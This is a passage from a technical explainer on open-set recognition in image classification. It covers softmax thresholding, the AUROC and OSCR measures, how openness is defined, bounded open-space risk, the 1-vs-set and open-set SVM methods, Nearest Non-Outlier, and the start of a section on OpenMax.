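# Open-set recognition: rejecting unknown classes by prototype distance, by the largest logit, and by bounding open-space risk

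## The task, the scores and the measures

Open-set recognition is a problem in machine learning, and most of the work on it concerns images. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, but in use it also receives inputs from classes not on the list. An open-set system has to label inputs from the listed classes correctly and reject all others. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first stated the problem formally in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). One of their examples is a program for biologists that should recognise a single species of fish but could wrongly label anything else in the pictures as that species.

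An open-set recognition system must recognise inputs from *known classes*, which have labelled training examples, and reject inputs from *unknown classes*, which appear only after training. Researchers disagree about how to reject unknown classes. Some want a provable limit on how far a class can extend from its training examples. Others train networks around a prototype, a representative point for each class, and reject inputs that lie far from every prototype. A third group argues that a strong ordinary classifier needs only a threshold on its highest raw score.

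### Why a raccoon becomes a dog

Take a network trained to tell dogs, frogs and birds apart, and give it a photograph of a raccoon. (Scheirer and colleagues use the same animals in a diagram.) The network first turns the photograph into a *feature vector* $\varphi$, a list of numbers that summarises the image; the space of all such lists is the *feature space*. A last layer multiplies $\varphi$ by a matrix of learned weights, $z = W\varphi$, which gives one raw score per class, the *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

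$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the raccoon's logits are 4 for dog, 1 for frog and 0 for bird. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probability of dog is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. An ordinary classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, so it labels the raccoon a dog.

Training on more photographs of dogs, frogs and birds would not help, because the classifier has no output for "none of these". The three probabilities sum to one whatever the photograph shows, and the class with the largest probability becomes the label. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) write in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes".

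The probability of 0.94 is also weak evidence that the input is a dog. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 would also give dog a probability of 0.94, even though no class has a high logit.

Geometrically, the classifier divides the whole feature space into a dog region, a frog region and a bird region. Much of the dog region lies far from every dog in the training set, but the classifier still labels a raccoon that lands there as a dog. Scheirer and colleagues call the risk of assigning labels so far from the training data open-space risk.

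The usual repair adds an *acceptance score* $s(x)$, a number meant to be high for inputs from known classes, and a threshold $\theta$:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_c \, p_c(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The simplest score is the largest probability, called the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP). The largest logit or closeness to a prototype can also serve as the score. With MSP and a threshold of 0.90, the raccoon is still classified as a dog. A threshold of 0.95 rejects it, along with every dog photograph that scores below 0.95. In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018) object that one global threshold assumes the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the labels are right. They also object that networks can give high probabilities to inputs unlike anything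 in their training data.

One could also add a fourth output, "other", and train it on pictures of assorted things. Such background examples are called *known unknowns* because the system sees them in training but they belong to none of the classes it must recognise. Training on them does not always make a classifier robust to other unknowns. When Dhamija and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with letters as the known unknowns, it became robust to small colour photographs of objects. When they used the photographs as known unknowns instead, it did not become robust to letters. No collection of known unknowns can cover everything that is not a digit, so the problem remains open-set.

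### Neighbouring tasks

Rejection is much older than open-set recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, sought the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate for printed characters corrupted by wear and noise. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the two rates. The optimal rule is to reject an input when its largest class probability falls below a threshold, which is determined by the relative losses assigned to an error and a rejection.

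Classification with a reject option has the same form as thresholding the MSP, but it assumes that every input belongs to some known class, as Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) stress in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*. Under that assumption, a low top probability means a close call between known classes, such as a blurred photograph that could equally be a frog or a bird. The optimality proof does not apply to the raccoon, because it belongs to no known class. Its true probability of being a dog is zero, but the softmax output is 0.94.

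Anomaly detection ignores class labels. A detector for the same photographs would pool dogs, frogs and birds into one "normal" class and flag the raccoon without telling a dog from a frog. Geng and colleagues argue that pooling also makes detection worse, because it discards the information that separates the known classes. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the unknown*, add that an anomaly detector may have to find anomalies already in its training data. They reserve the term novelty detection for cases where the training data contain no anomalies and the new classes arrive later.

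*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the task closest to open-set recognition. It flags inputs that do not come from the training distribution, and an input can depart from that distribution in two ways. Under *semantic shift*, the class changes, as when a raccoon is photographed on the same lawn as the dogs in the training set. Under *covariate shift*, the class stays the same but its appearance changes, as in a charcoal drawing of a dog. An open-set system should reject the raccoon and, ideally, still label the drawing "dog", whereas a detector that flags every departure from the training distribution flags both.

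Barcina-Blanco and colleagues name two further differences. First, some OOD methods train on outliers, which in their view conflicts with the assumptions of open-set recognition. This distinction is weak, since Dhamija and colleagues train on known unknowns and present the result as open-set classification. Second, the tests differ. Open-set studies usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, whereas OOD studies treat a whole dataset as familiar and quite different datasets as foreign. Switching datasets can change both the classes and the look of the images, so a detector may do well by relying on image style alone.

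### Measuring both halves of the task

An open-set system can fail by accepting a raccoon, by rejecting a dog, or by accepting a dog and calling it a frog. The common measures differ in which of these failures they count. Here are ten invented photographs, in order of their MSP:

| Photograph | Class | Most probable label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | known | dog | 0.99 |
| Frog 1 | known | frog | 0.97 |
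| Bird 1 | known | frog (wrong) | 0.95 |
| Raccoon | unknown | dog | 0.94 |
| Dog 2 | known | dog | 0.90 |
| Fox | unknown | dog | 0.85 |
| Bird 2 | known | bird | 0.80 |
| Frog 2 | known | frog | 0.60 |
| Lizard | unknown | frog | 0.55 |
| Truck | unknown | bird | 0.50 |

Each threshold yields three rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of known inputs that the system accepts, whether or not it labels them correctly. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. The *correct classification rate* (CCR) is the share of known inputs that it both accepts and labels correctly. At a threshold of 0.90, the system accepts four of the six known photographs and labels three of those four correctly. It also accepts one of the four unknown photographs. The true positive rate is therefore 4/6, the CCR 3/6 and the FPR 1/4.

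*AUROC* is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, so it can be computed by counting pairs. Six known and four unknown photographs make 24 pairs. Dog 1, Frog 1 and Bird 1 each outscore all four unknowns, Dog 2 outscores three, and Bird 2 and Frog 2 outscore two each. The known photograph therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Random scores would average 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

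*FPR95* is the FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of the known inputs. With only six known inputs, that means accepting all six, so the threshold must drop to 0.60. This threshold also accepts the raccoon and the fox, so FPR95 is 2/4, or 50%.

The *open-set classification rate* (OSCR), which Dhamija and colleagues adapted from a curve in face recognition, plots the CCR against the FPR. A threshold of 0.95 rejects every unknown photograph and gives a CCR of 2/6, because Bird 1 is accepted with the wrong label and doesn't count. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 accepts the raccoon and then Dog 2, whose correct label raises the CCR to 3/6. Once the fox is also accepted, the CCR can reach its maximum of 5/6, which is the classifier's accuracy without rejection. The area under the curve is 15/24, or 0.63. *OpenAUC* (2022) proves that such an area equals the probability that a random known input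 gets its correct label and outscores a random unknown one.

If the classifier now labels Dog 1 a frog and Frog 1 a bird but every score stays the same, accuracy on the known classes falls from 5/6 to 3/6. The AUROC stays at 0.79, as it would if all six labels were wrong, because it doesn't use the predicted labels. The area under the OSCR curve falls to 7/24, or 0.29.

Many papers therefore report AUROC alongside closed-set accuracy (accuracy on the known classes with rejection switched off). Neal and colleagues reasonably argue for reporting both because nobody knows during training how common unknown inputs will be, and combined measures such as overall accuracy depend on an arbitrary threshold as well as on the model. *OpenAUC* replies that two separate numbers cannot show how the two kinds of error occur together. In the ten-photograph example, if Bird 1 were labelled correctly and Frog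 2 mislabelled instead, accuracy would still be 5/6 and the AUROC 0.79, but the OSCR area would rise from 0.63 to 17/24, or 0.71. The area would rise because a moderate threshold rejects a mislabelled Frog 2, which scores 0.60, but not a mislabelled Bird 1, which scores 0.95.

Reducing the OSCR curve to one number causes problems. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, complain that many publications report a single "OSCR" without explaining how they computed it. They also note that some networks give so many inputs a probability of practically 1 that no threshold reaches a low FPR. The curve then ends early, at a different point for each method, so the areas under the curves are not comparable.

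A single area also doesn't show how a classifier performs at low FPRs, which matter most in use. Dhamija and colleagues tested a plain softmax digit classifier on Devanagari characters, an unknown script. When it accepted 10% of the Devanagari characters, it accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits. That share fell to 8% when it accepted 1% of the Devanagari characters, and to zero when it accepted 0.1%. Bisgin and colleagues therefore report the CCR at a few fixed FPRs. Practice has not settled, and *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports both the area and the CCR at an FPR of 5%.

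### Splitting a dataset, and how open the split is

Nobody can collect examples of every class a system might meet, so researchers simulate unknown classes with labelled data. They randomly choose some classes of a dataset as the known ones and train the network only on the training images of those classes. They then test it on held-out images from all the classes, where the correct answer for an image from any other class is "unknown". Neal and colleagues repeat this over five random splits of the classes and average the results.

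CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. One draw might make dog, frog, bird, horse, ship and airplane known and leave cat, deer, automobile and truck unknown, so that a cat, like the raccoon, should be rejected. Because all ten categories come from the same collection, the split produces a semantic shift with little change in the style of the pictures.

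*Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition* (2021) lists the splits in common use:

- Six known and four unknown classes for CIFAR-10 and for two sets of digits, the handwritten MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN.
- Twenty known and 180 unknown classes for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the large ImageNet collection.
- Four known classes from CIFAR-10 with 10 or 50 unknown ones from the related CIFAR-100, under the names CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50.

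Descriptions of the last item differ slightly. The 2021 paper draws both the known and the unknown classes at random, while *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020) uses the four vehicle classes of CIFAR-10 as known and only animals as unknown, a considerably sharper contrast than a random draw would usually give.

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a number for how open such a problem is:

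$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The target classes are those the system must recognise, and the testing classes are all the known and unknown classes in the test. With six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes known, there are 6 training, 6 target and 10 testing classes, so the openness is $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or 13.4%. With 20 of the 200 TinyImageNet classes known, it is $1 - \sqrt{40/220}$, or 57.4%. Openness is zero when the test has no unknown classes and the system must recognise every class it trained on.

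The openness formula can give a negative value when a system trains on more classes than it has to recognise. Geng and colleagues give the example of 10 training, 3 target and 15 testing classes. They replace the number of target classes in the formula with the number of training classes, which leaves both figures above unchanged.

A more serious limitation is that openness only counts classes and ignores how similar they are. CIFAR+50 has an openness of 62.9%, higher than TinyImageNet's, even in the version where the system only has to tell animals from vehicles. Bisgin and colleagues built larger tests from ImageNet in which they controlled the similarity between known and unknown classes. In two of these tests the known classes are dog breeds. The unknown classes are things like devices, vehicles and food in the first, and other four-legged animals in the second. A plain softmax network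 classified the dogs about equally well in both, at 68%, but the AUROC of its MSP was 0.88 against the distant classes and 0.77 against the four-legged animals. The second test is also smaller, so similarity may not account for the whole drop.

Results on the small splits are also noisy. On CIFAR-10, Neal and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.677 for a softmax threshold and 0.699 for their own method, each with a standard deviation of 0.038 across the five partitions. The scores varied more with the choice of classes than with the choice of method, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that one method is better unless both ran on the same partitions.

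## The case for limiting how far a class can reach

Scheirer and colleagues aimed their argument at the *support vector machine* (SVM), a standard image classifier when they wrote. A linear SVM separates one class from the others with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a *hyperplane* in more. It places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Every point on the dog side gets the label "dog", and that side is a *half-space*, which extends without limit away from the boundary.

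Using the widest gap between the dogs and the frogs to place the boundary is sensible, because there are examples on both sides. There are no examples on the far side of the dogs, but the region labeled "dog" still extends there without limit. A linear SVM's dog score even rises with distance from the boundary, so a raccoon that lands far behind the dogs gets a higher dog score than the dogs do.

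Labels in that region are also unstable. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate how one extra training example can tilt the boundary. A five-degree tilt moves the boundary by about 0.09 at a distance of 1 from the pivot, but by 8.7 at a distance of 100. A single unrelated training example can therefore change the label of a distant point.

Adding more negative examples has the same limits as using known unknowns. Scheirer and colleagues accept that object detectors do well with millions of negatives from thousands of classes, but only when those negatives are a good sample of the inputs the detector will receive.

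One argument for limiting how far a class can reach rests on the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Far from all training data, nothing favours "dog" over "frog" or over a class that nobody has thought of. A classifier that outputs "dog" there has no evidence for its answer, so there should be a limit on how far from the known data it can assign a label.

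This is convincing for points very far from everything, but it leaves open how far is too far. A classifier that never labels anything beyond its training examples is useless, since every new dog differs a little from the old ones. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as a trade-off. The recognition function $f$, which equals 1 where the system accepts a point as a dog and 0 elsewhere, should minimise

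$$R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$$

Here $R_O$ is the open-space risk, $R_E$ is the *empirical risk*, which measures errors on the training data, and $\lambda$ weights the empirical risk. Minimizing $R_O$ alone would lead the system to reject everything, and minimizing $R_E$ alone would be ordinary classification. In their experiments $\lambda$ is 1 and $R_E$ is the inverse of the *F-measure*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that the system accepts).

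### Open compared with what?

To compute the first term, one has to say where open space begins. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015), draw a ball of radius $r$ around every training example $x_i$ and one very large ball $S_o$ around everything. Open space is what remains of the large ball after removing the small ones:

$$O = S_o - \bigcup_i B_r(x_i)$$

The radius $r$ is a free choice, and a larger one leaves less open space. The risk in the 2013 paper is then a ratio of volumes:

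$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The risk is the open volume that the system labels "dog" divided by all the volume that it labels "dog", so it can never exceed 1.

In a 2019 survey, *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult and colleagues changed the denominator, dividing the accepted open volume by the accepted volume near the training data. If the first definition gives a risk of $\rho$, the second gives $\rho/(1-\rho)$, so a risk of 0.5 becomes 1 and a risk of 0.99 becomes 99. Both definitions rank classifiers in the same order, but the later one has no upper limit and gives infinite risk to an accepted region that extends forever. "Bounded open-space risk" in this sense means finite risk, which need not be small.

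For a half-space, Scheirer and colleagues use a simpler model in which open space is the shell between an inner ball of radius $r_y$ that holds the training data and an outer ball of radius $r_o$. If the boundary passes through the common centre, the 2013 risk in $d$ dimensions is

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_y}{r_o}\right)^d$$

In two dimensions, with radii of 1 and 100, the risk is 0.9999. Volume is a problematic measure in many dimensions, because nearly any region that extends slightly past the data has a risk close to 1. One of the image descriptions in the 2013 experiments has 3,780 dimensions. If the outer ball there is only 1% wider than the inner one, all but a fraction of about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ of the accepted volume is in open space.

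Volume stands in for the probability that an unknown input lands in a given region, because that probability is not known. Scheirer and colleagues made risk proportional to relative volume because probability spread evenly over an infinite space would not sum to one. They call their formula only one theoretical possibility. It assigns a high risk to a huge accepted region that no photograph ever reaches, and a low risk to a small one next to the dog class where many foxes might fall.

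### Two parallel planes

The first algorithm to use these ideas was the *1-vs-set machine*, also from the 2013 paper. It gives the dog region a far edge by adding a second plane parallel to the first, so the system accepts only points in the *slab* between them. Training starts with a linear SVM, which sets the orientation of both planes. The planes first enclose the positive training examples. A greedy search then moves them inward or outward, one training score at a time, to reduce the combined risk. A final step shifts each plane into the gap between neighbouring examples by an amount the user can set.

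For this search Scheirer and colleagues replaced the ratio of volumes with a penalty that is easier to compute. If $w$ is the distance between the planes and $w^+$ is the width needed to hold all the positive examples, the main part of the penalty is

$$\frac{w}{w^+} + \frac{w^+}{w}$$

The first fraction grows as the slab widens, and the second grows as it narrows. Their sum is smallest when $w = w^+$, so if nothing else affected the width, the slab would be exactly as thick as the positive data. Two more terms let the user weight the space next to each plane.

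Scheirer and colleagues argue that a slab's open-space risk is zero because a slab of fixed thickness fills a share of the outer ball that tends to zero as the ball grows. The limit is correct, but the calculation divides by the volume of the whole ball, whereas their definition of open-space risk divides by the volume that the system accepts.

The choice of denominator decides the result, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose that all training data lie in a disc of radius 1, that everything outside it is open, and that the outer disc has a radius of 100. Compare a half-plane through the centre, a slab 0.5 wide with one edge at the centre, and a disc of radius 1.2 around the data:

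| Accepted region | Open part as a share of the outer disc | Risk by the 2013 definition | Risk by the 2019 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | 50% | 0.9999 | 9,999 |
| Slab, 0.5 wide | 0.3% | 0.99 | 104 |
| Disc of radius 1.2 | 0.004% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

At least 99% of the slab lies outside the data disc, although the slab looks almost as safe as the small disc when measured against the whole outer disc. As the outer radius grows, the slab's share of the outer disc approaches zero, but its risk approaches 1 under the 2013 definition and grows without limit under the 2019 definition. The half-plane's risk has the same limits under those two definitions. Only the small disc's risk does not depend on the outer radius.

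Denzler, Rodner and colleagues point out in *Beyond the closed-world assumption* that the regions between the planes remain unbounded in some directions. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) likewise concludes that the slab reduces open-space risk without removing it, because it still occupies infinite space.

The second plane helped in practice. Scheirer and colleagues trained on classes from Caltech 256, an image collection, and took the negative test images from ImageNet. In the smaller version of the experiment, with 88 classes, they trained each classifier on one positive class and five negative ones, then tested it against 87 negative classes. The larger version, with 212 classes, used six negative classes in training and 211 in testing. The 1-vs-set machine built on an ordinary two-class SVM had a significantly better F-measure than linear SVMs in almost every comparison.

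A separate test with the 88 classes varied the number of negative classes used in training. With only three, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false positives than a linear SVM, and 10,377 fewer than an SVM with a *radial kernel*, which measures similarity by distance and can draw curved boundaries. The extent of the accepted region alone does not easily explain why the radial SVM made more false positives than the linear one. Scheirer and colleagues describe radial kernels as having a bounded volume, whereas a linear SVM accepts a whole half-space.

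Face verification showed a similar pattern. With 12 known people and no impostors, the 1-vs-set machine and the linear SVM had about the same F-measure. As the experimenters added up to 82 impostors, the 1-vs-set machine's F-measure became much higher than the SVM's. These results support giving a class a far edge, but they cannot test the claim of zero risk, because a slab extends infinitely and a finite set of photographs covers only part of it.

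### Scores that fade with distance

A more thorough remedy is to limit the class in every direction. Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014) do this in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* with *compact abating probability* (CAP) models. In these models, the probability of belonging to a class abates, or falls, as a point moves from the known data toward open space. A suitable threshold on this probability encloses a region that is compact in the mathematical sense, meaning closed and limited in extent.

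A classifier could score a point as $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest training dog. The score is 1 at a training example, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3. A threshold of 0.1 accepts only points within 2.3 of some training dog, so with ten training dogs the accepted region is ten balls of that radius, which may overlap. If open space begins at a distance of 2.3, the open-space risk is zero. If it begins closer, raising the threshold enough makes the risk zero again.

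Softmax probabilities do not fade in this way. Bendale and Boult discuss a *nearest class mean* classifier, which averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns an input to the closest average. A common version applies softmax to the negative distances. If two class means lie at 0 and 2 on a line and the distance used is half the squared distance, a point at 3 has a probability of 0.98 of belonging to the second class. For a point at 100, that probability is 1 to more than 80 decimal places, although the nearest mean is 98 units away. This happens because, as with logits, only the difference between the two scores counts.

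Bendale and Boult trace the fault to normalisation. Dividing by the sum over all classes makes sense only if the list of classes is complete, which it isn't when there are unknown classes. The probabilities also change whenever somebody adds a class, so a threshold chosen for 50 classes may not suit 200.

Two SVM methods from 2014 use *extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually high or low values. The Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM) first rejects points far from a class, using a CAP model trained on only that class. It then combines the estimated probability that the input belongs to the class with the estimated probability that it does not belong to the negatives. Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) introduced a simpler method, PI-SVM, which fits a probability of inclusion to the lowest scores among each class's own training examples. Their laboratory's page at the University of Colorado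 Colorado Springs describes W-SVM as generally more accurate but requiring more computation.

### Adding scores and projecting them

Real systems combine scores and transform features, and Bendale and Boult give two theorems on whether the guarantee still holds after these operations. The first covers a weighted sum of CAP models for the same class, $M(x) = \sum_j c_j M_j(x)$, with each weight $c_j$ between 0 and 1. For any risk level $\delta \ge 0$, some threshold keeps the open-space risk of the sum at or below $\delta$.

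In the proof, each model has a threshold that confines it to a compact region with no open space. With a common threshold strict enough for all the models, the sum can accept a point only if the point lies in one of these regions. The union of finitely many such regions is also compact and contains no open space. For example, if three scores with weights of at most 1 sum to more than 0.3, at least one of them exceeds 0.1, so with the score $e^{-d}$ the point is within about 2.3 of an example. The same argument applies to taking the largest score over several classes.

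The second theorem concerns a linear transformation $x' = Tx$ of the feature space. If a CAP model has a risk of at most $\delta$ in the transformed space, its risk in the original space is below $\varepsilon\delta$ for some factor $\varepsilon$. When $T$ can be undone, as with a rotation or a stretch, it multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

A projection from $n$ dimensions down to $m$ is harder, because each accepted point in the small space corresponds to a whole line, plane or larger flat space in the original. The proof cuts these off at the outer ball of radius $r_o$. If $V$ is the accepted open volume in the small space, the accepted open volume in the original space is at most

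$$V \times (2r_o)^{n-m}$$

which is zero if $V$ is zero. Bendale and Boult note that if $V$ is not zero, the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions.

When a classifier projects a plane onto a line and accepts an interval 0.5 long, the region it accepts in the plane is the slab from the earlier example. The slab has finite area only because the outer ball, here a disc, cuts it off. The class itself still has no limit in the discarded direction.

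The condition of zero risk is also stricter than it looks, because Bendale and Boult define open space on the line as the projection of every open point in the plane. Points far above and below the dogs project onto the same stretch of line as the dogs, so that stretch counts as open too. A model on the line then has zero risk only if it accepts no interval at all. If a point on the line instead counted as open only when it was far from the projected training examples, an interval over the dogs would have zero risk. The corresponding slab in the plane would not, however, so the theorem would fail at $\delta = 0$. The theorem therefore gives little practical assurance for projections.

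Bendale and Boult note that a threshold with zero open-space risk exists, but warn that at that threshold "there may be minimal or no generalization ability". For example, a dog detector that accepts only near-copies of its training photographs satisfies the first theorem. They also say that a reject option alone does not limit open-space risk. Rejecting points close to a linear SVM's boundary leaves the rest of the half-space accepted, and they do not consider thresholding the layers of a convolutional network sufficient either.

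### Nearest Non-Outlier

Bendale and Boult apply the theory in an algorithm called *Nearest Non-Outlier* (NNO). It starts from the nearest class mean classifier and keeps its learned linear projection $W$, which brings images of the same class closer together. It then replaces the softmax probability with a score for each class $i$ that falls in a straight line with distance from the class mean $\mu_i$:

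$$\hat{f}_i(x) = \frac{\Gamma(\frac{m}{2}+1)}{\pi^{m/2}\,\tau^m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\lVert W^\top x - W^\top \mu_i \rVert\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions after projection, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which appears in the formula for the volume of a ball. The score is highest at the class mean and falls linearly with distance, reaching zero at $\tau$ and becoming negative beyond it. NNO rejects an input if none of its class scores is positive. Otherwise, it picks the class with the highest score.

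The fraction in front is the inverse of the volume of a ball of radius $\tau$. Bendale and Boult intend it to make the score integrate to 1 like a probability, but in $m$ dimensions the total is $1/(m+1)$. In one dimension, for example, the tent is $2\tau$ wide and $1/(2\tau)$ high, so its area is one half. This error doesn't change any decision, because every class has the same fraction. The rule is to find the nearest class mean, accept its label if the distance is below $\tau$, and reject the input otherwise. With $\tau = 5$, an image 3 units from the dog mean and 6 from the frog mean is labeled a dog. An image 7 units from the dog mean and farther from every other mean is rejected as unknown.

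The radius $\tau$ alone therefore determines which inputs are rejected. Bendale and Boult set it by *cross-class validation*, a procedure from Jain and colleagues that divides the training classes into two groups, fits the classifier on one, and treats the other as unknown. After three such splits, they chose the radius with the best F-measure among those with recall of at least 90%. The recall condition matters because a system that rejects everything can look accurate when most of the test inputs are unknown. The chosen radius was 5,000 in the units of the projected space.

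Using held-out classes to choose a threshold is reasonable, but it has little to do with the theorems. The procedure never computes an open-space risk, and the chosen radius may be far from the zero-risk one. The theory guarantees that the accepted balls are finite in the projected space, but the held-out classes determine their size.

The experiments used the 2010 edition of the ImageNet competition, which has 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images. Bendale and Boult treated 500 categories as known and 500 as unknown, and described each image by counts of 1,000 "visual words", which are groups of similar local patterns. They were also studying *open-world recognition*, in which people label some of the rejected inputs and the system learns the new classes. Adding a class to NNO only requires computing one more average.

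The first experiment started with a projection learned from 50 classes and added further classes until there were 200. With no unknown classes in the test, NNO and nearest class mean performed about equally well. With up to 500 unknown classes, the accuracy of nearest class mean fell sharply, while that of NNO declined gradually. The second experiment started with 200 classes and grew to 500. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes in the final test, NNO did almost 74% better than nearest class mean. Results varied by about one percentage point across three splits of the classes.

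That 74% is less impressive than it sounds, because nearest class mean cannot reject anything and so gets every unknown image wrong. The comparison shows that rejecting is better than not rejecting, but not that a tent-shaped score rejects better than, say, a threshold on the softmax probability. Bendale and Boult criticise such a threshold in theory but leave it out of the comparison.

The 1-vs-set machine is a fairer comparison for NNO because it can reject inputs. It did slightly better than NNO with 50 known classes, although its class regions extend infinitely and NNO confines each class to a ball in the projected space. With 200 known classes, it did worse. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the result at 50 classes is not evidence against bounding itself, but it does not suggest that NNO worked because of its bound.

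### The sign of one number

A radial kernel seems to offer a bound without any redesign. An SVM with such a kernel scores a point $x$ by its similarity to selected training examples $x_i$, the *support vectors*:

$$f(x) = \sum_i y_i \alpha_i e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x \rVert^2} + b$$

The labels $y_i$ are +1 for dogs and −1 for everything else, the weights $\alpha_i$ are never negative, $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity fades, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The SVM accepts the point as a dog if $f(x)$ is positive.

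A theorem in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) states that the SVM's accepted open space is bounded if and only if the bias $b$ is negative. Far from the data, every similarity tends to zero, so $f(x)$ tends to $b$. If $b$ is negative, the SVM rejects everything beyond some distance and the dog region is bounded, but if $b$ is positive, it accepts everything beyond some distance.

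Suppose one dog is at 0 and one frog is at 1 on a line, with $\gamma$ and both weights equal to 1. With a bias of −0.1, the SVM labels points from about −1.5 to 0.4 as dogs and rejects the rest. With a bias of +0.1, it rejects only a stretch around the frog and labels the rest of the line as dogs. With a bias of zero, it labels every point below 0.5 as a dog, which is the same kind of half-space a linear SVM produces, even though the kernel is nonlinear. Mendes Júnior and colleagues note that with zero bias the result depends on the training examples, so no bound is guaranteed in general.

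Their remedy adds one term to the quantity that an SVM minimises in training:

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + \lambda b$$

The first two terms are the usual ones, which favour a wide margin and penalise examples that violate it by $\xi_i$. The third rewards a low bias, and $\lambda$ again sets the balance between open-space risk and training errors. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some value of $\lambda$ makes the bias negative. Their parameter search discards any model whose bias is not negative. They have not proved that the chosen $\lambda$ will still make the bias negative when the SVM is trained on the full data, but they never had to retrain for that reason. The method is now known as the open-set SVM.

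The extra term is often unnecessary. When Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained ordinary radial SVMs on one class against all the others, most already had a negative bias, but only about half did when trained on pairs of classes. Their informal explanation is that examples from many other classes tend to surround the positive class and close off its region. They suggest that this is why radial SVMs have done well in object detection, where negatives far outnumber positives.

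The 2019 version of the paper by Mendes Júnior and colleagues sorts nine methods by whether they guarantee a bound. Four do not: the ordinary radial SVM, a variant that shifts its boundary toward the positive class, the 1-vs-set machine and PI-SVM. According to the paper, PI-SVM can leave an unbounded region if the bias falls within the range of scores used to fit its probabilities. Boult co-authored this paper and the ones that introduced the 1-vs-set machine and PI-SVM, so the list in effect corrects his group's earlier work. The methods with a guarantee include W-SVM, because of its one-class stage, and the Extreme Value Machine of Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), which builds CAP models around individual training examples.

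The guarantee is an imperfect predictor of which methods perform best. Mendes Júnior and colleagues compared all nine on a range of data sets with 3, 6, 9 or 12 known classes. The open-set SVM ranked first on most measures, but PI-SVM, which has no bound, and the Extreme Value Machine were close behind.

A deep network can have bounded open-space risk without rejecting any unknown inputs. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) notes that inputs such as pixel values have a fixed range. If the network combines finitely many functions with bounded outputs, its feature vectors all lie inside some box. Adding a rule that rejects everything outside the box then gives any classifier bounded open-space risk. The proof is correct, but no real input produces features outside the box, so the rule never rejects anything and the network still classifies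 the raccoon as a dog. To reject the raccoon, the network needs a much tighter limit around each class, which Bendale and Boult (2016) attempted with OpenMax.

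## OpenMax: carrying the bound into deep networks

The softmax output of a deep network does not necessarily decrease with distance from the training data, so the theorems on CAP models do not cover it. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) replaced the softmax step with *OpenMax*, which works on an already trained network. OpenMax measures how far an input lies from the classes with the highest logits, lowers those logits accordingly, and adds the amount removed to an extra output for "unknown".

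OpenMax was partly a response to *fooling images*, which other researchers had recently generated. People cannot recognise these patterns as anything, but a network assigns each one to some class with near certainty. A threshold on the softmax probability cannot reject such an image without also rejecting genuine photographs.

### Distances between patterns of logits

Limiting how far a class extends requires a space in which to measure distance, and Bendale and Boult chose the space of logits. AlexNet, the convolutional network in their experiments, has 1,000 logits, one for each ImageNet class. They call the full list of logits an *activation vector*.

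OpenMax compares activation vectors because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces high logits for great white sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. A fooling image generated to be classified as a hammerhead has a high hammerhead logit, but the process that generated it did not adjust the related logits to match, so its activation vector lies far from those of real hammerheads.

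OpenMax represents each class by a *mean activation vector* $\mu_j$, the average over the training images that the network classified correctly. It then computes the distance from each of those images to the mean. According to the notes that Bendale and Boult released with their code, AlexNet correctly classified 1,224 of the 1,300 training images in one category, which gives 1,224 distances.

Nearest Non-Outlier can use one radius for every class because its learned projection makes the classes similar in spread. Logits don't go through such a projection, and some classes are much more scattered than others. OpenMax therefore needs a separate model of distance for each class.

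### Fitting the largest distances

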